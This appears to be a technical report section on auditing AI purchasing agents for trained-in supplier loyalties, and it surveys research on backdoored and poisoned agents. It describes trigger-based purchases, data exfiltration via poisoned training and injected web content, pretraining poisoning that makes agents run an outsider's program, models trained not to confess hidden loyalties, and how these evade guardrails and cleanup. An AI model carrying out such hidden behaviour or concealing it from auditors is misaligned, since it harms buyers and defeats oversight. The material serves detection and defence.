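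Changing a name can hide a trained preference. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when Khan and colleagues gave its name, but only 53% of the time when they gave its handle on the social network X. The model apparently didn't associate the handle with the name. Researchers should therefore keep every supplier's name unchanged in a rewording test and test names only in the identity swap.

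The same precautions apply to tool descriptions. The earlier experiments with MCP servers show that different styles of praise for the same server can greatly change how often agents choose it, so one rewrite isn't enough. If a search step selects the tools, rewording a description may also remove that tool from the list the agent sees. The company should give the agent the same list of tools each time.

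### How much should survival count?

Testing whether a preference survives contrary instructions and rewording can misclassify both trained preferences and those caused by inputs. Ordinary familiarity with a brand comes from training, but an instruction to buy the cheapest paper can override it. A claim on a web page can still influence the agent after a warning and a rewrite. A note in the agent's memory can also survive rewording, because the agent loads it whenever the topic comes up.

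A likelihood ratio expresses how much a test result should change the company's view. It compares how often each origin would produce that result:

new odds of a trained preference = old odds × P(survives | trained) / P(survives | input-driven).

Suppose that 70% of trained preferences and 40% of input-driven ones survive the test. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates for product preferences in agents. Survival then multiplies the odds that the preference came from training by 0.70/0.40 = 1.75. If the two origins seemed equally likely before the test, the probability of training rises from 50% to about 64%. If the preference fades, the ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 and the probability falls to about 33%, so the origin remains quite uncertain either way.

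A strong preference is more likely to survive both a contrary instruction and a rewording, whether it came from training or from the inputs. The second result therefore partly repeats the first, and passing both tests doesn't justify multiplying the odds that the preference was trained by 1.75 twice. Suppose that among preferences that survive the instruction, 80% of trained ones and 65% of input-driven ones also survive rewording. Surviving the rewording then multiplies the odds by only about 1.23, and passing both tests multiplies them by about 2.2.

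The company also has to decide beforehand what counts as survival. One reasonable rule is that C must keep at least half of its lead over an even split. C's 70% share is 50 points above an even split, so it would have to stay at 45% or more. In the shopping task, GPT-4o originally lost 19.5 points and still lost 8.5 after the warning, so 44% of the effect remained. That counts as fading under this rule, but it would count as survival if the rule required only a third.

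Whether a preference survives also depends on how close the options are in quality. When Tang and colleagues made the best job candidate better on two criteria instead of one, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 98% or above whatever cue they added. The company should keep the five paper offers equal throughout, because a better offer from a rival could make a preference disappear, whether it came from training or from the inputs.

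### Changing the words but keeping the claim

The likelihood ratio depends on the test. A general request to be fair may leave both trained and input-caused preferences in place, and a direct order to buy from someone else may override both, so either test could give a ratio close to 1. The most informative test is to replace an exact phrase on the page with different words that mean the same thing, because this can reveal a trained trigger.

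Suppose C's page contains the phrase "winner of the Northern Office Award", and the company changes it to "took first prize at Northern Office's annual awards". If the award persuades the agent, the new wording should work about as well. If training taught the agent to favor C whenever it sees the original phrase, the preference should disappear. Its disappearance would then be evidence of training, the opposite of what the proposed signature predicts. If rewording removed 80% of preferences with such a trigger and only 10% of those based on persuasion (again, invented figures), a disappearance would multiply the odds of a trigger over persuasion by eight.

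As a check, the company makes the reverse edit, restoring the exact phrase but in a sentence saying that a firm outside the list was the winner of the Northern Office Award. An agent that was persuaded by the award should go back to choosing C about 20% of the time, while one with a trigger for the phrase should still favor C. Running both edits on a reference model as well helps rule out the simpler explanation that the rewritten sentence is just weaker advertising.

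Some triggers depend on meaning and would survive this rewording. For example, the models that Lamerton and Roger trained responded to the views a user expressed rather than to a password. A trained preference for C's name that is always active would also survive both edits, because neither changes the name.

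## Can a trained loyalty pass for a response to web or tool content?

If training has taught the purchasing agent to favor supplier C only when it reads a certain phrase, a web page containing that phrase can look persuasive. Deleting the page lowers C's share from 70% to 20%, so leave-one-out gives the page a score of 0.50, the same as the sentence about the award. Both results are correct, since this agent would not have favored C without the page. But a reference model that reads the same page still picks C about 20% of the time, because it was not trained to respond to the phrase.

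This is the pattern described at the start, in which the preference depends on both the model and the context. Security researchers use the term "backdoor" for a trained behavior that stays hidden until a trigger appears. Anyone who knows the trigger phrase can switch the preference on or off by editing a page, without changing the model.

### Shopping agents with a planted preference

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, built something very close to a product loyalty. They trained a small Llama 2 agent to buy Adidas sneakers whenever Adidas appeared in its search results, even if other products suited the user better. On 100 new requests whose search results all included Adidas, the agent did this 78% of the time, compared with 9% for an agent without this training and 7% for one trained instead on 50 ordinary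 sneaker purchases. Adidas's fame can't explain the difference, because all three agents began as the same model.

The trained agent's first searches stayed normal. A log would show it searching for sneakers in general, finding an Adidas listing and buying it, so the listing would appear to have influenced the choice. The agent completed 89% of these tasks, compared with 86% for the other two agents, but its purchases scored much lower on average (about 40, against 64 and 55). On shopping tasks unrelated to sneakers, it scored slightly higher than the other two.

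Deleting the Adidas listing would reveal little here, because it removes the trigger and the product together. Comparing this agent with the others shows the effect of training.

In a second version, a user's request for sneakers triggered the agent to add "Adidas" to its own search. With the most training examples, it did this in every test. Its context would then hold only Adidas products, so the search results would look like the cause of its choice. In a third version, an agent learned to prefer one of three translation tools, and its success at its tasks stayed about the same.

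*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested models before and after training them to buy a target product when a trigger appeared in a shopping site's content. Across three small models and two training methods, the trained agents bought the product in 94% to 100% of runs with the trigger and never without it. Before this training, the same models never bought it in either condition. Half of the training data contained the planted behavior, so these rates show that the behavior can be trained in but not how likely that is to happen.

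### Three points of entry

Companies often train agents using data and models from elsewhere. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied how a planted behavior could enter an agent whose developer acts in good faith. They used the benchmarks τ-Bench, where agents handle customer-service requests with tools, and WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. The planted behavior was to send a user's private data to an outside server. Favoring a seller is a different harm, but a loyalty could enter by the same routes.

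| Point of entry | How the behavior gets in | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | An outsider supplies recorded sessions, a few of which contain the trigger and the unwanted action | 97% on τ-Bench with 2.5% of the data poisoned; 99% on WebArena with 1% |
| Base model | The developer starts from a model that already has the behavior and trains it further on clean data | Over 90% on τ-Bench; 100% on WebArena |
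| Environment | A web page or tool result misleads the agent that records the sessions | 100% on τ-Bench; 92% on WebArena |

In the environment route, web or tool content first trains in a behavior and later triggers it. A developer lets a strong "teacher" agent work on websites and records what it does. An attacker with no access to the training data can inject an instruction into one page that gets the teacher to misbehave. A smaller "student" agent then learns from the recording and misbehaves too when it encounters the same text.

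Since the trigger in this case is an instruction, the student might have obeyed it without any poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues tested this and found that, before training, the student obeyed the injected text in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. After training, these rates rose to 100% and 92%, which is evidence that most of the effect on τ-Bench, and about half of it on WebArena, depended on the training.

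However, the untrained student was also a much worse agent. It completed 23% of the τ-Bench tasks and under 1% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 44% and 16% after training, so some of the increase may come from greater competence. A student trained on clean recordings would be a better control. Such a control is also useful because, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a model that sees the trigger during training learns to recognize it even if nobody attached a behavior to it.

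Training can also make a model more obedient to marked injected text in general, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*.

### What the detectors caught

Boisvert and colleagues first tried to catch the poisoned sessions before training by running four guardrail models, classifiers that flag harmful content, over the data. When an outsider had poisoned the data directly, no guardrail caught more than 8% of the bad sessions. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the harmless sessions on τ-Bench, largely because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers. When the poison came from the environment, one guardrail caught 69% of the bad web sessions with no false alarms, but only about 10% of the bad sessions on τ-Bench.

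Guardrails that monitored the finished agent did little better. In the environment tests, the more effective of the two cut the trigger's success rate on WebArena from 92% to 85%, and neither had any effect on τ-Bench.

Boisvert and colleagues tried a method called Watch the Weights on agents built on a compromised base model. It finds the main directions in which training changed the weights and flags any task that activates them unusually strongly. It flagged every task with the trigger, but also 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the data they used to define normal activity, which differed from the agent's actual tasks. A company with data closer to its agent's tasks might get fewer false alarms.

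A loyalty to supplier C would probably be harder to detect than a data leak, because buying paper from C is an ordinary purchase, while sending a customer's card number to a stranger is wrong in almost any context.

### Can a trigger survive later training?

Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned τ-Bench agent with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the trigger's success rate stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent never lost reward for responding to it. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task would have earned full reward. This kind of training also wouldn't penalize an agent for buying from C if C's paper met the request.

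In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted the behavior much earlier. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an outsider's program. They then turned each model into a command-line agent in three clean stages: training on example answers, training on preferred answers and reinforcement learning.

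They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string placed in text that the agent reads, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Model size (parameters) | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
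| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third, so the clean stages barely changed it. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain rare associations better through later training. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, so we don't know how far the trend continues.

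Because these rates allow 32 attempts, they are higher than a company would see in single runs. A 92.7% rate requires an average chance per attempt of at least 1 − 0.073^(1/32), or about 8%. If the chance were 8% on every attempt, someone who ran a triggered prompt five times would miss the behavior about two thirds of the time.

Two controls show that the behavior depended on both the poisoned training and the trigger. Models trained without the poisoned text never issued the command, even when they read the trigger. Without the trigger, poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model, so ordinary ability tests did not reveal the poisoning.

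An earlier checkpoint can be a misleading reference model. After pretraining alone, the poisoned models rarely responded to the trigger because they had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. The behavior emerged after the first stage of training on clean data. A company comparing checkpoints from before and after that stage would blame the clean data, although the association was already in the weights.

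Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command and leave open whether more flexible behavior would last as well. Ordering from one named supplier is fairly close to a fixed command, but quietly shaping a whole purchasing process in C's favor is not, so that behavior may not last as well.

### When cleanup redirects the behavior

A company that suspects a trigger usually doesn't know what it is, so it can't train the response away directly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method on the model Qwen3-8B. The defender trains the model to respond to a second trigger with a known action, then trains that response away, hoping that the response to the original trigger will disappear too.

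The first step alone erased the original behavior in about 56% of 115 experiments. The behavior fully persisted in about 15% and partly persisted in about 10%. In the other 19% or so, the old trigger now set off the new action (rerouting). When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original action never persisted, but rerouting could still occur.

Rerouting could easily mislead the purchasing company. After retraining, C's share might fall to 20% in the original context while the phrase on C's page now makes the agent favor supplier D. The company should therefore compare all of the agent's choices with and without the page, not just its purchases from C.

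The second step removed most of what was left. When the researchers trained the model to ignore the second trigger and do the user's task, the original action's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

A model can still recognize a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. After refusal training, the models still announced the second trigger every time but no longer acted on it. In another model, the researchers found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers after the cleanup had restored normal answers. A company that finds such traces can't conclude that the agent still acts on the trigger.

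An attacker can make cleanup harder by planting several behaviors together. When one model had two to four planted behaviors, the first cleanup step erased only about 36% of them. But when the researchers directly trained away one behavior whose trigger they knew, 52 of 60 measurements of the others also fell below 5%.

These results are more encouraging than those for ordinary clean training, which left Boisvert and colleagues' planted behavior almost intact. But Huang and colleagues used only one small model, and their triggers were in the system prompt or the user's request rather than a web page.

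### Signs of a trigger

Text may be a trigger if it changes an agent's choice far more than its meaning warrants. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that names the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city. After poisoned training, adding a meaningless two-word phrase makes it agree with the user's mistake. Unlike that phrase, an industry award gives an agent some reason to trust a supplier.

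A large effect isn't enough, though, because the agent should buy much more from C if C halves its price. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about harmless words that an answer properly depends on, so it multiplies each word's influence on the output by a measure of how poorly the surrounding text explains the word. A price on a product page would score low because it fits the surrounding text, while a stray phrase with the same influence would score high.

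If the preference suddenly disappears after a small change in wording, that also favors a trigger. Paraphrasing the name of C's award tests for this. Traditional triggers are exact strings, and changing one character can be enough to disable them. Moving the phrase can also help. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) reports on a trigger that tolerated some rewording but weakened when a few irrelevant words came before it. Adding a few irrelevant words should seldom weaken persuasive text that much.

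The strongest sign is that the text fails to move a reference model. When two models read identical input, a difference between them can't come from the input alone, which is the reasoning *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies when it compares clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. In the experiments on agents, the gap was large:

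| Trigger | Trained model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Adidas in search results (Yang and colleagues) | 78% | 7–9% |
| Content of a shopping site (Wang and colleagues) | 94–100% | 0% |
| File path, largest model, 32 attempts (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 0% |
| Injected instruction on τ-Bench (Boisvert and colleagues) | 100% | 17% |
| Injected instruction on WebArena (Boisvert and colleagues) | 92% | 41% |

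Persuasive text usually works on more than one model. The misleading product pages in SafeGEO affected models from four developers by similar amounts. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) found that short, plausible additions to product descriptions also raised a product's rank on models they weren't written for. But in Chu and Hou's skincare study, the most aggressive claims of authority usually persuaded GPT-4o-mini and rarely worked on Claude Sonnet. One unaffected reference model is therefore weaker evidence than several from different developers.

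The reference model must also lack the trigger, but it may have it if both models learned from the same poisoned web text.

### When the trigger is a meaning

Some triggers are topics or ideas instead of fixed phrases. For example, an agent might favor C whenever its pages discuss recycling. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) compared triggers made of specific words with triggers based on meaning, such as any question about a certain company. They expected the signal from meaning-based triggers to be spread across the whole prompt.

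A trigger spread across many sentences would weaken the sign of disproportionate effect. If ten sentences about recycling together set off the loyalty, each may have only a small influence, and all of them fit naturally on a supplier's page. Recycling is also a sensible reason to choose a supplier, so a large effect on the agent's choice might not look strange. Triggers made of fixed text can look ordinary too. In Boisvert and colleagues' web tests, a trigger that resembled normal page text worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length, trained with the same share of poisoned data, worked 8% of the time.

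Sensitivity to wording also becomes less useful, because a paraphrased trigger can still set off the trained behavior. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained models on harmful medical advice that always came with an instruction about the format of the answer. When one model was given that instruction with unrelated questions, 21.8% of its answers were harmful or hostile. Two rewordings of the instruction lowered the rate to 11.2% and 10.0%, and without any instruction it was below 0.2%. With a different trigger, a sentence about a duck, one variation produced such answers more often than the original.

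Saxena concludes that the models responded to meaning. But the rewordings all kept distinctive parts of the original, either the same formatting tags or the word "duck". They show that a trigger can survive rewording, but the model may have relied on those parts.

A trigger can also have a graded effect. The models in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) learned to favor Catholicism when a prompt hinted at Ronald Reagan. Words specific to Reagan had the strongest effect. Mentioning the United States had a weaker effect, though a stronger one than unrelated topics such as jazz. An agent with a similar loyalty to C might respond strongly to "recycled paper", less to "sustainable sourcing" and slightly to "green office". An agent that valued recycling but had no loyalty to C could show the same pattern.

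Comparison with a reference model remains useful, but the gap may shrink for two reasons. Praise for recycling could persuade the reference model too, and the trained model may show some of the behavior in the supposedly neutral context, because a broad topic is hard to remove completely. When Saxena used financial advice instead of medical advice, one model gave harmful answers 40% of the time with the trigger and 16% without it. Saxena attributes the elevated 16% rate to how much financial ideas overlap with general knowledge.

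It may be harder to train a model to favor something than to turn it against something. Das and colleagues found that both kinds of trigger were poor at producing a positive bias, while triggers based on meaning were generally better at producing a negative one. They measured the tone of answers rather than purchases. Still, a loyalty to C could appear as unfair criticism of its rivals, so the company should also check which suppliers lose orders when the suspected topic appears.

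Suppose the recycling text raises C's share from 20% to 70% in the suspect agent and from 20% to 35% in the reference model. The suspect may have a trained loyalty to C that the topic triggers, or it may give recycling more weight than the reference model does. To tell which, the company can move the text to supplier D's page and rewrite it to describe D. If the agent gives recycling more weight, it should then buy more from D. If it has a trained loyalty to C, it should keep favoring C, or choose evenly again if only text about C triggers the loyalty.

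## What can auditors learn from the model and its training records?

Every test described so far starts from a page, phrase or topic that the company already suspects. A company with no such suspicion can question the model, examine its weights or search its training records. Anyone who can use an agent can question it, but examining the weights requires a copy of them, and usually only the developer has the training records.

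### Questioning a model that hides a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested how much questioning reveals about their three models, which have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. All three showed their loyalty to one politician about 70% of the time when the user held the extreme views that activated it. The auditors worked at five levels of knowledge. At the first, they knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, that models can have secret loyalties. At the other three, they also knew which views activated the loyalty, which politician it favored, or both.

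At each level, the researchers tried five fixed questioning techniques and collected 30 answers per technique from each model. At the first three levels, no technique revealed the loyalty in any model. Knowing the condition didn't help auditors who didn't know the principal. Detection rose a little once they knew the politician's name:

| Technique, with the principal known | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
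|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Write the start of its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Write the start of its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Have it continue plain text, outside the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Have it write the user's messages too | 10% | 0% | 7% |

The highest rate, 17%, is five answers out of 30, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. Across all the models, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, and the researchers confirmed 71 of them by hand. After that check, none of the untrained models' answers in these tests counted as revealing such a loyalty. Models under this kind of pressure often invent a hidden objective to go along with the question.

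The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model. It gave the trained models scores close to those of the untrained ones until it had information identifying both the principal and the condition.

The purchasing company is in a similar position to the auditors who knew only the principal, because it suspects supplier C but doesn't know what might trigger the preference. It can expect to learn little from asking the agent about C, since a denial is almost no evidence and the agent might make up a confession.

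An auditor who sees loyal-looking behavior needs a baseline, since the smallest untrained model produced such behavior under pressure more often than the trained one. Lamerton and Roger told the auditor everything about the 7-billion-parameter model's loyalty, then, as a control, repeated the audit with the names of four matched politicians in place of the real principal's. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the fixed techniques, 18% of 50 answers revealed a loyalty to the real principal, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. When the researchers told Petri the principal but not the condition, the results for the real principal and the others did not clearly differ.

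The company could do the same with suppliers about as well known as C. If it also had to guess the principal, testing 20 suppliers under ten possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 4,000 conversations, and the right condition might not be among the ten.

### Which tools help an auditor

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a larger set of models in *AuditBench*. They trained 14 hidden behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behavior in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 56 models.

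An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and ended with ten guesses about its behavior. The researchers counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. The table shows the average success rate with ordinary chat alone and with one added tool:

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Many plain-text prompts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
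| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the answer filled in | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write a varied batch of prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty tool did harm because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

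In one of the 14 behaviors, which resembles favoring a particular customer, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through chat. But when a tool had the models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. A company could similarly have its agent write purchase requests and check whether C appears repeatedly.

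How the researchers had trained a behavior mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A preference learned through practice purchases is probably more like one learned from demonstrations than one learned from documents, so 22.2% may be the better guide, although Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning in training environments.

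The results for document-trained models may also be too optimistic. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) found that training a finished model on invented documents disturbs its other beliefs. One such model gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3% before training. Such side effects can give an auditor clues that a more careful developer would not leave.

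The ranking of tools may also change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better version of the honesty tool found 83% to 91% of the behaviors in document-trained models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original, so the original's poor result doesn't show that examining a model's internals is useless.

### Comparing the model with its starting point

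An auditor who has both the suspect model and the model it was made from can look for what changed. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to prefer the soft drink Fanta. They chose a checkpoint that favored Fanta when asked about drinks but didn't bring it up otherwise. The auditing tool Petri, instructed to look for preferences but given no hint about the topic, found the Fanta preference in 10 of 30 sessions.

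The researchers then attached a small add-on to the original model and trained it to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 ordinary prompts unrelated to drinks. The suspect model's output probabilities differ slightly from the original's on every prompt. Part of the difference is a consistent shift toward the favored brand, and the rest is scattered changes that tend to hide that shift. An add-on too small to copy all the changes learns mainly the consistent shift. With the add-on attached, the original model showed the preference openly, and Petri found it in all 30 sessions.

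Larger copies worked less well. A full copy of the model trained to imitate the suspect also reproduced the preference, but Petri detected it in only 47% of sessions, apparently because the copy had also learned the masking changes.

This is the most promising method here for a company that doesn't suspect a particular supplier, because it doesn't require a guess about the brand. It does require the weights of the starting model, and it finds only what has changed since then, so it would miss a preference for C that the starting model already had. The test was also favorable to the method, because the researchers created the preference by training the model to behave as if it had a biased system prompt, and their add-on acts much like a system prompt. They report some success in other settings, including after further training.

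### Measuring how easily the model learns a behavior

A model that already has a hidden behavior should need less training to show it openly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used this as a test. They trained models on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behavior but updated only a small share p of the adjustable weights, then compared the result with unrestricted training:

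R = behavior score after updating a share p ÷ behavior score after updating all the adjustable weights.

A high R at a small p suggests that the behavior was already in the model. The examples don't have to include the trigger, which is useful when the trigger is unknown.

In the first experiment, the researchers planted five behaviors, such as leaving out safety warnings, in copies of Qwen3-8B. Each behavior appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody was reviewing the answers. The researchers couldn't distinguish these copies from clean ones using ten leading prompts per behavior, but they could for all five behaviors by updating 5% of the weights on open examples.

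The test also worked on a behavior that nobody is known to have planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the weights updated, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0 for two behaviors the model isn't known to have (angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs).

The researchers then moved on to smaller AuditBench models, made from Qwen3-14B. For a fair test, they used only models that showed their documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Only 7 of 13 models qualified, and the method distinguished all seven from the ordinary model. The researchers didn't try it on the other six, which included the two most like an agent that favors a supplier: the model with the secret loyalty to Russia and one that subtly promoted itself.

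Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm. The company could write 200 examples of an agent choosing C from equal offers, and 200 for each of several equally famous suppliers, then see which preference the agent learns fastest. Without the other suppliers for comparison, the company might mistake the agent's familiarity with C for a hidden loyalty.

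### Reading intentions from ordinary answers

In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) looked for traces of a hidden intention in answers that seem normal. Amram used a system prompt to tell a small model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday questions, such as what to do after getting too much change, and Amram removed any answer that looked suspicious.

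The detector was a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. It read each question after one of two descriptions, A and B, of the assistant. Description A included the secret wish and B did not. The score for an answer x to a question q is

log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q),

and Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. A batch from the secretly harmful model outscored a batch from the ordinary one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1, when simply asked to judge the same answers, managed 48%, and the model that had written them managed 36%.

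The company can't use this to tell whether a preference was trained in, because the intention came from a system prompt. Amram also trained new models on the filtered answers and ran them without that prompt, and the base model separated those just as well, so the same trace can come from the context or from the weights. When the description said only that the assistant "has a hidden intention", with no opportunity to act on it, a model whose prompt merely told it to love owls also scored high. Amram concludes that such a vague description mostly detects that some system prompt is present.

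The method also needs a list of specific suspicions to test. When the base model used 30 answers to choose among six possible prompts, it picked the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

### Finding the stage where the preference appears

If these tests suggest that the preference is in the weights, the training records may show how it got there. Developers usually save checkpoints between stages, and they can run the paper order on each one with the same saved context. If C's share is 20% after tuning on example answers and 70% after practice in training environments, the environments are the obvious place to look for the cause.

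But a preference can first appear in one stage and have its cause in an earlier one. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, built small models with a dormant behavior that harmless further training would release. The behavior was to mention "McDonald" in answers, as a simple form of advertising. The table shows how often the phrase appeared before and after training on four ordinary datasets:

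| Starting model | Before | General instructions | Code | Math | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Clean Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Compromised Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Clean Phi-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Math training raised the rate from 0.3% to 65.3% in the compromised Phi-2 model but left it at 0.0% in the clean one, so the entire rise depended on the compromised starting model. Someone who compared only the two compromised checkpoints would wrongly blame the math data. The calculation is the same as in the four-cell comparison, with training data in place of context: (65.3 − 0.3) − (0.0 − 0.0) = 65 points.

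The developer can test whether the suspected training stage caused the preference by repeating that stage on a starting model believed to be clean. The developer can also train the original starting model on a different harmless dataset. Code, math and medical questions have little in common, so when training on each of them leads the model to produce the same advertising phrase, the cause is probably the starting model.

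The rerun has to use the original settings. In repeated runs on the compromised Llama model, the phrase appeared in an average of 43.6% of answers after medical training with one optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) and 0.4% with another. A developer who switched from the first optimizer to the second for the rerun might wrongly conclude that the medical training was harmless.

A planted behavior can appear late even if the attacker didn't design it to. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the planted command also appeared only after a clean stage of training.

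### Searching the training data

Once the developer has chosen a training stage to examine, it can search that stage's data. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and trained a model on each mixture. The models still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the relevant test conversations. The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were as training data.

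| Share of data that was poisoned | Conversations with the highest rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These counts are tiny, but the monitor did much better than chance without being told who the principal was, and one genuine find is enough to start an investigation. The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data than in the finished models. Even when auditors knew the politician's name, no fixed technique revealed the loyalty in more than 3.3% of the models' answers.

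However, the poisoned conversations stood out because they encouraged violence. A practice task in which the agent buys paper from supplier C would look harmless to the same monitor. Auditors may also have fewer examples to find. Training in the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, but fewer than 900 examples were enough to make the model declare its love for the politician every time a fixed phrase appeared. A trigger phrase that makes an agent order from C is more like that fixed phrase than like the loyalty.

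Training can give a model a preference that never appears in the training text. Talaei and colleagues gave a model a preference for Fanta by training it on text that had nothing to do with Fanta. The preference passed through small differences in the probabilities that a biased copy of the model assigned to unrelated words. Searching the training text for the brand's name would find nothing, so the developer also needs a record of which model produced the text and what that model's system prompt contained.

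Training data attribution starts with a behavior and looks for the examples that produced it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that find text the model has memorized from methods that estimate how much each example changed the model's behavior. The second kind suits a purchasing preference better, since the training data may contain no sentence that matches it. According to *Traceprop* (2026), the usual methods of this kind need one or two extra passes through all the training data, which can take more compute than the fine-tuning itself, though a developer can avoid this by recording the necessary information during training. With reinforcement learning, the developer must also save the agent's attempts and their scores, because the agent learned from those as well as from the tasks.

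### Retraining without one vendor's tasks

Attribution scores are estimates, and the direct way to test them is to retrain the model without the suspected data. *Concept Influence* (2026) did this with data that had made a small model more malicious. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the maliciousness, while training on those examples alone increased it. The scoring methods were less reliable on data, such as grade-school math problems, that differed from the material they had been tuned to.

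No published study appears to have retrained an agent without one vendor's environments, but the design is fairly clear. Suppose a single vendor wrote many of the purchasing tasks. The developer returns to the checkpoint before that stage and trains four versions, several times each:

1. All the original tasks.
2. All tasks except this vendor's.
3. All tasks except an equal number from other vendors.
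4. All the original tasks, with the supplier names in this vendor's tasks shuffled.

Auditors can easily overlook that reinforcement learning can make a model prefer one of several equally good options even when nothing in the data favors it. If three repeated training runs on the same tasks produce one model that favors C, one that favors D and one that favors nobody, the preference was probably an accident of the original run.

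If C's share is reliably 70% in the first version, 25% in the second and 68% in the third, this vendor's tasks caused most of the preference for C. (These figures are invented.) The third version is needed because less practice alone may change how much an agent relies on familiar names. The fourth keeps everything the tasks teach except the names, so it shows whether the names were responsible. If the share stays near 70% without this vendor's tasks, other vendors' tasks may also favor C. Removing one source then changes little, as with removing one of ten web pages that repeat the same praise.

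### What would show intent

Even if retraining clearly traces the preference to one vendor's tasks, the developer still doesn't know whether anyone wanted it. The developer can't tell from the agent's behavior, because models can learn preferences that nobody chose to reward. Song and colleagues' models learned to favor one shop even though the reward didn't depend on the shop.

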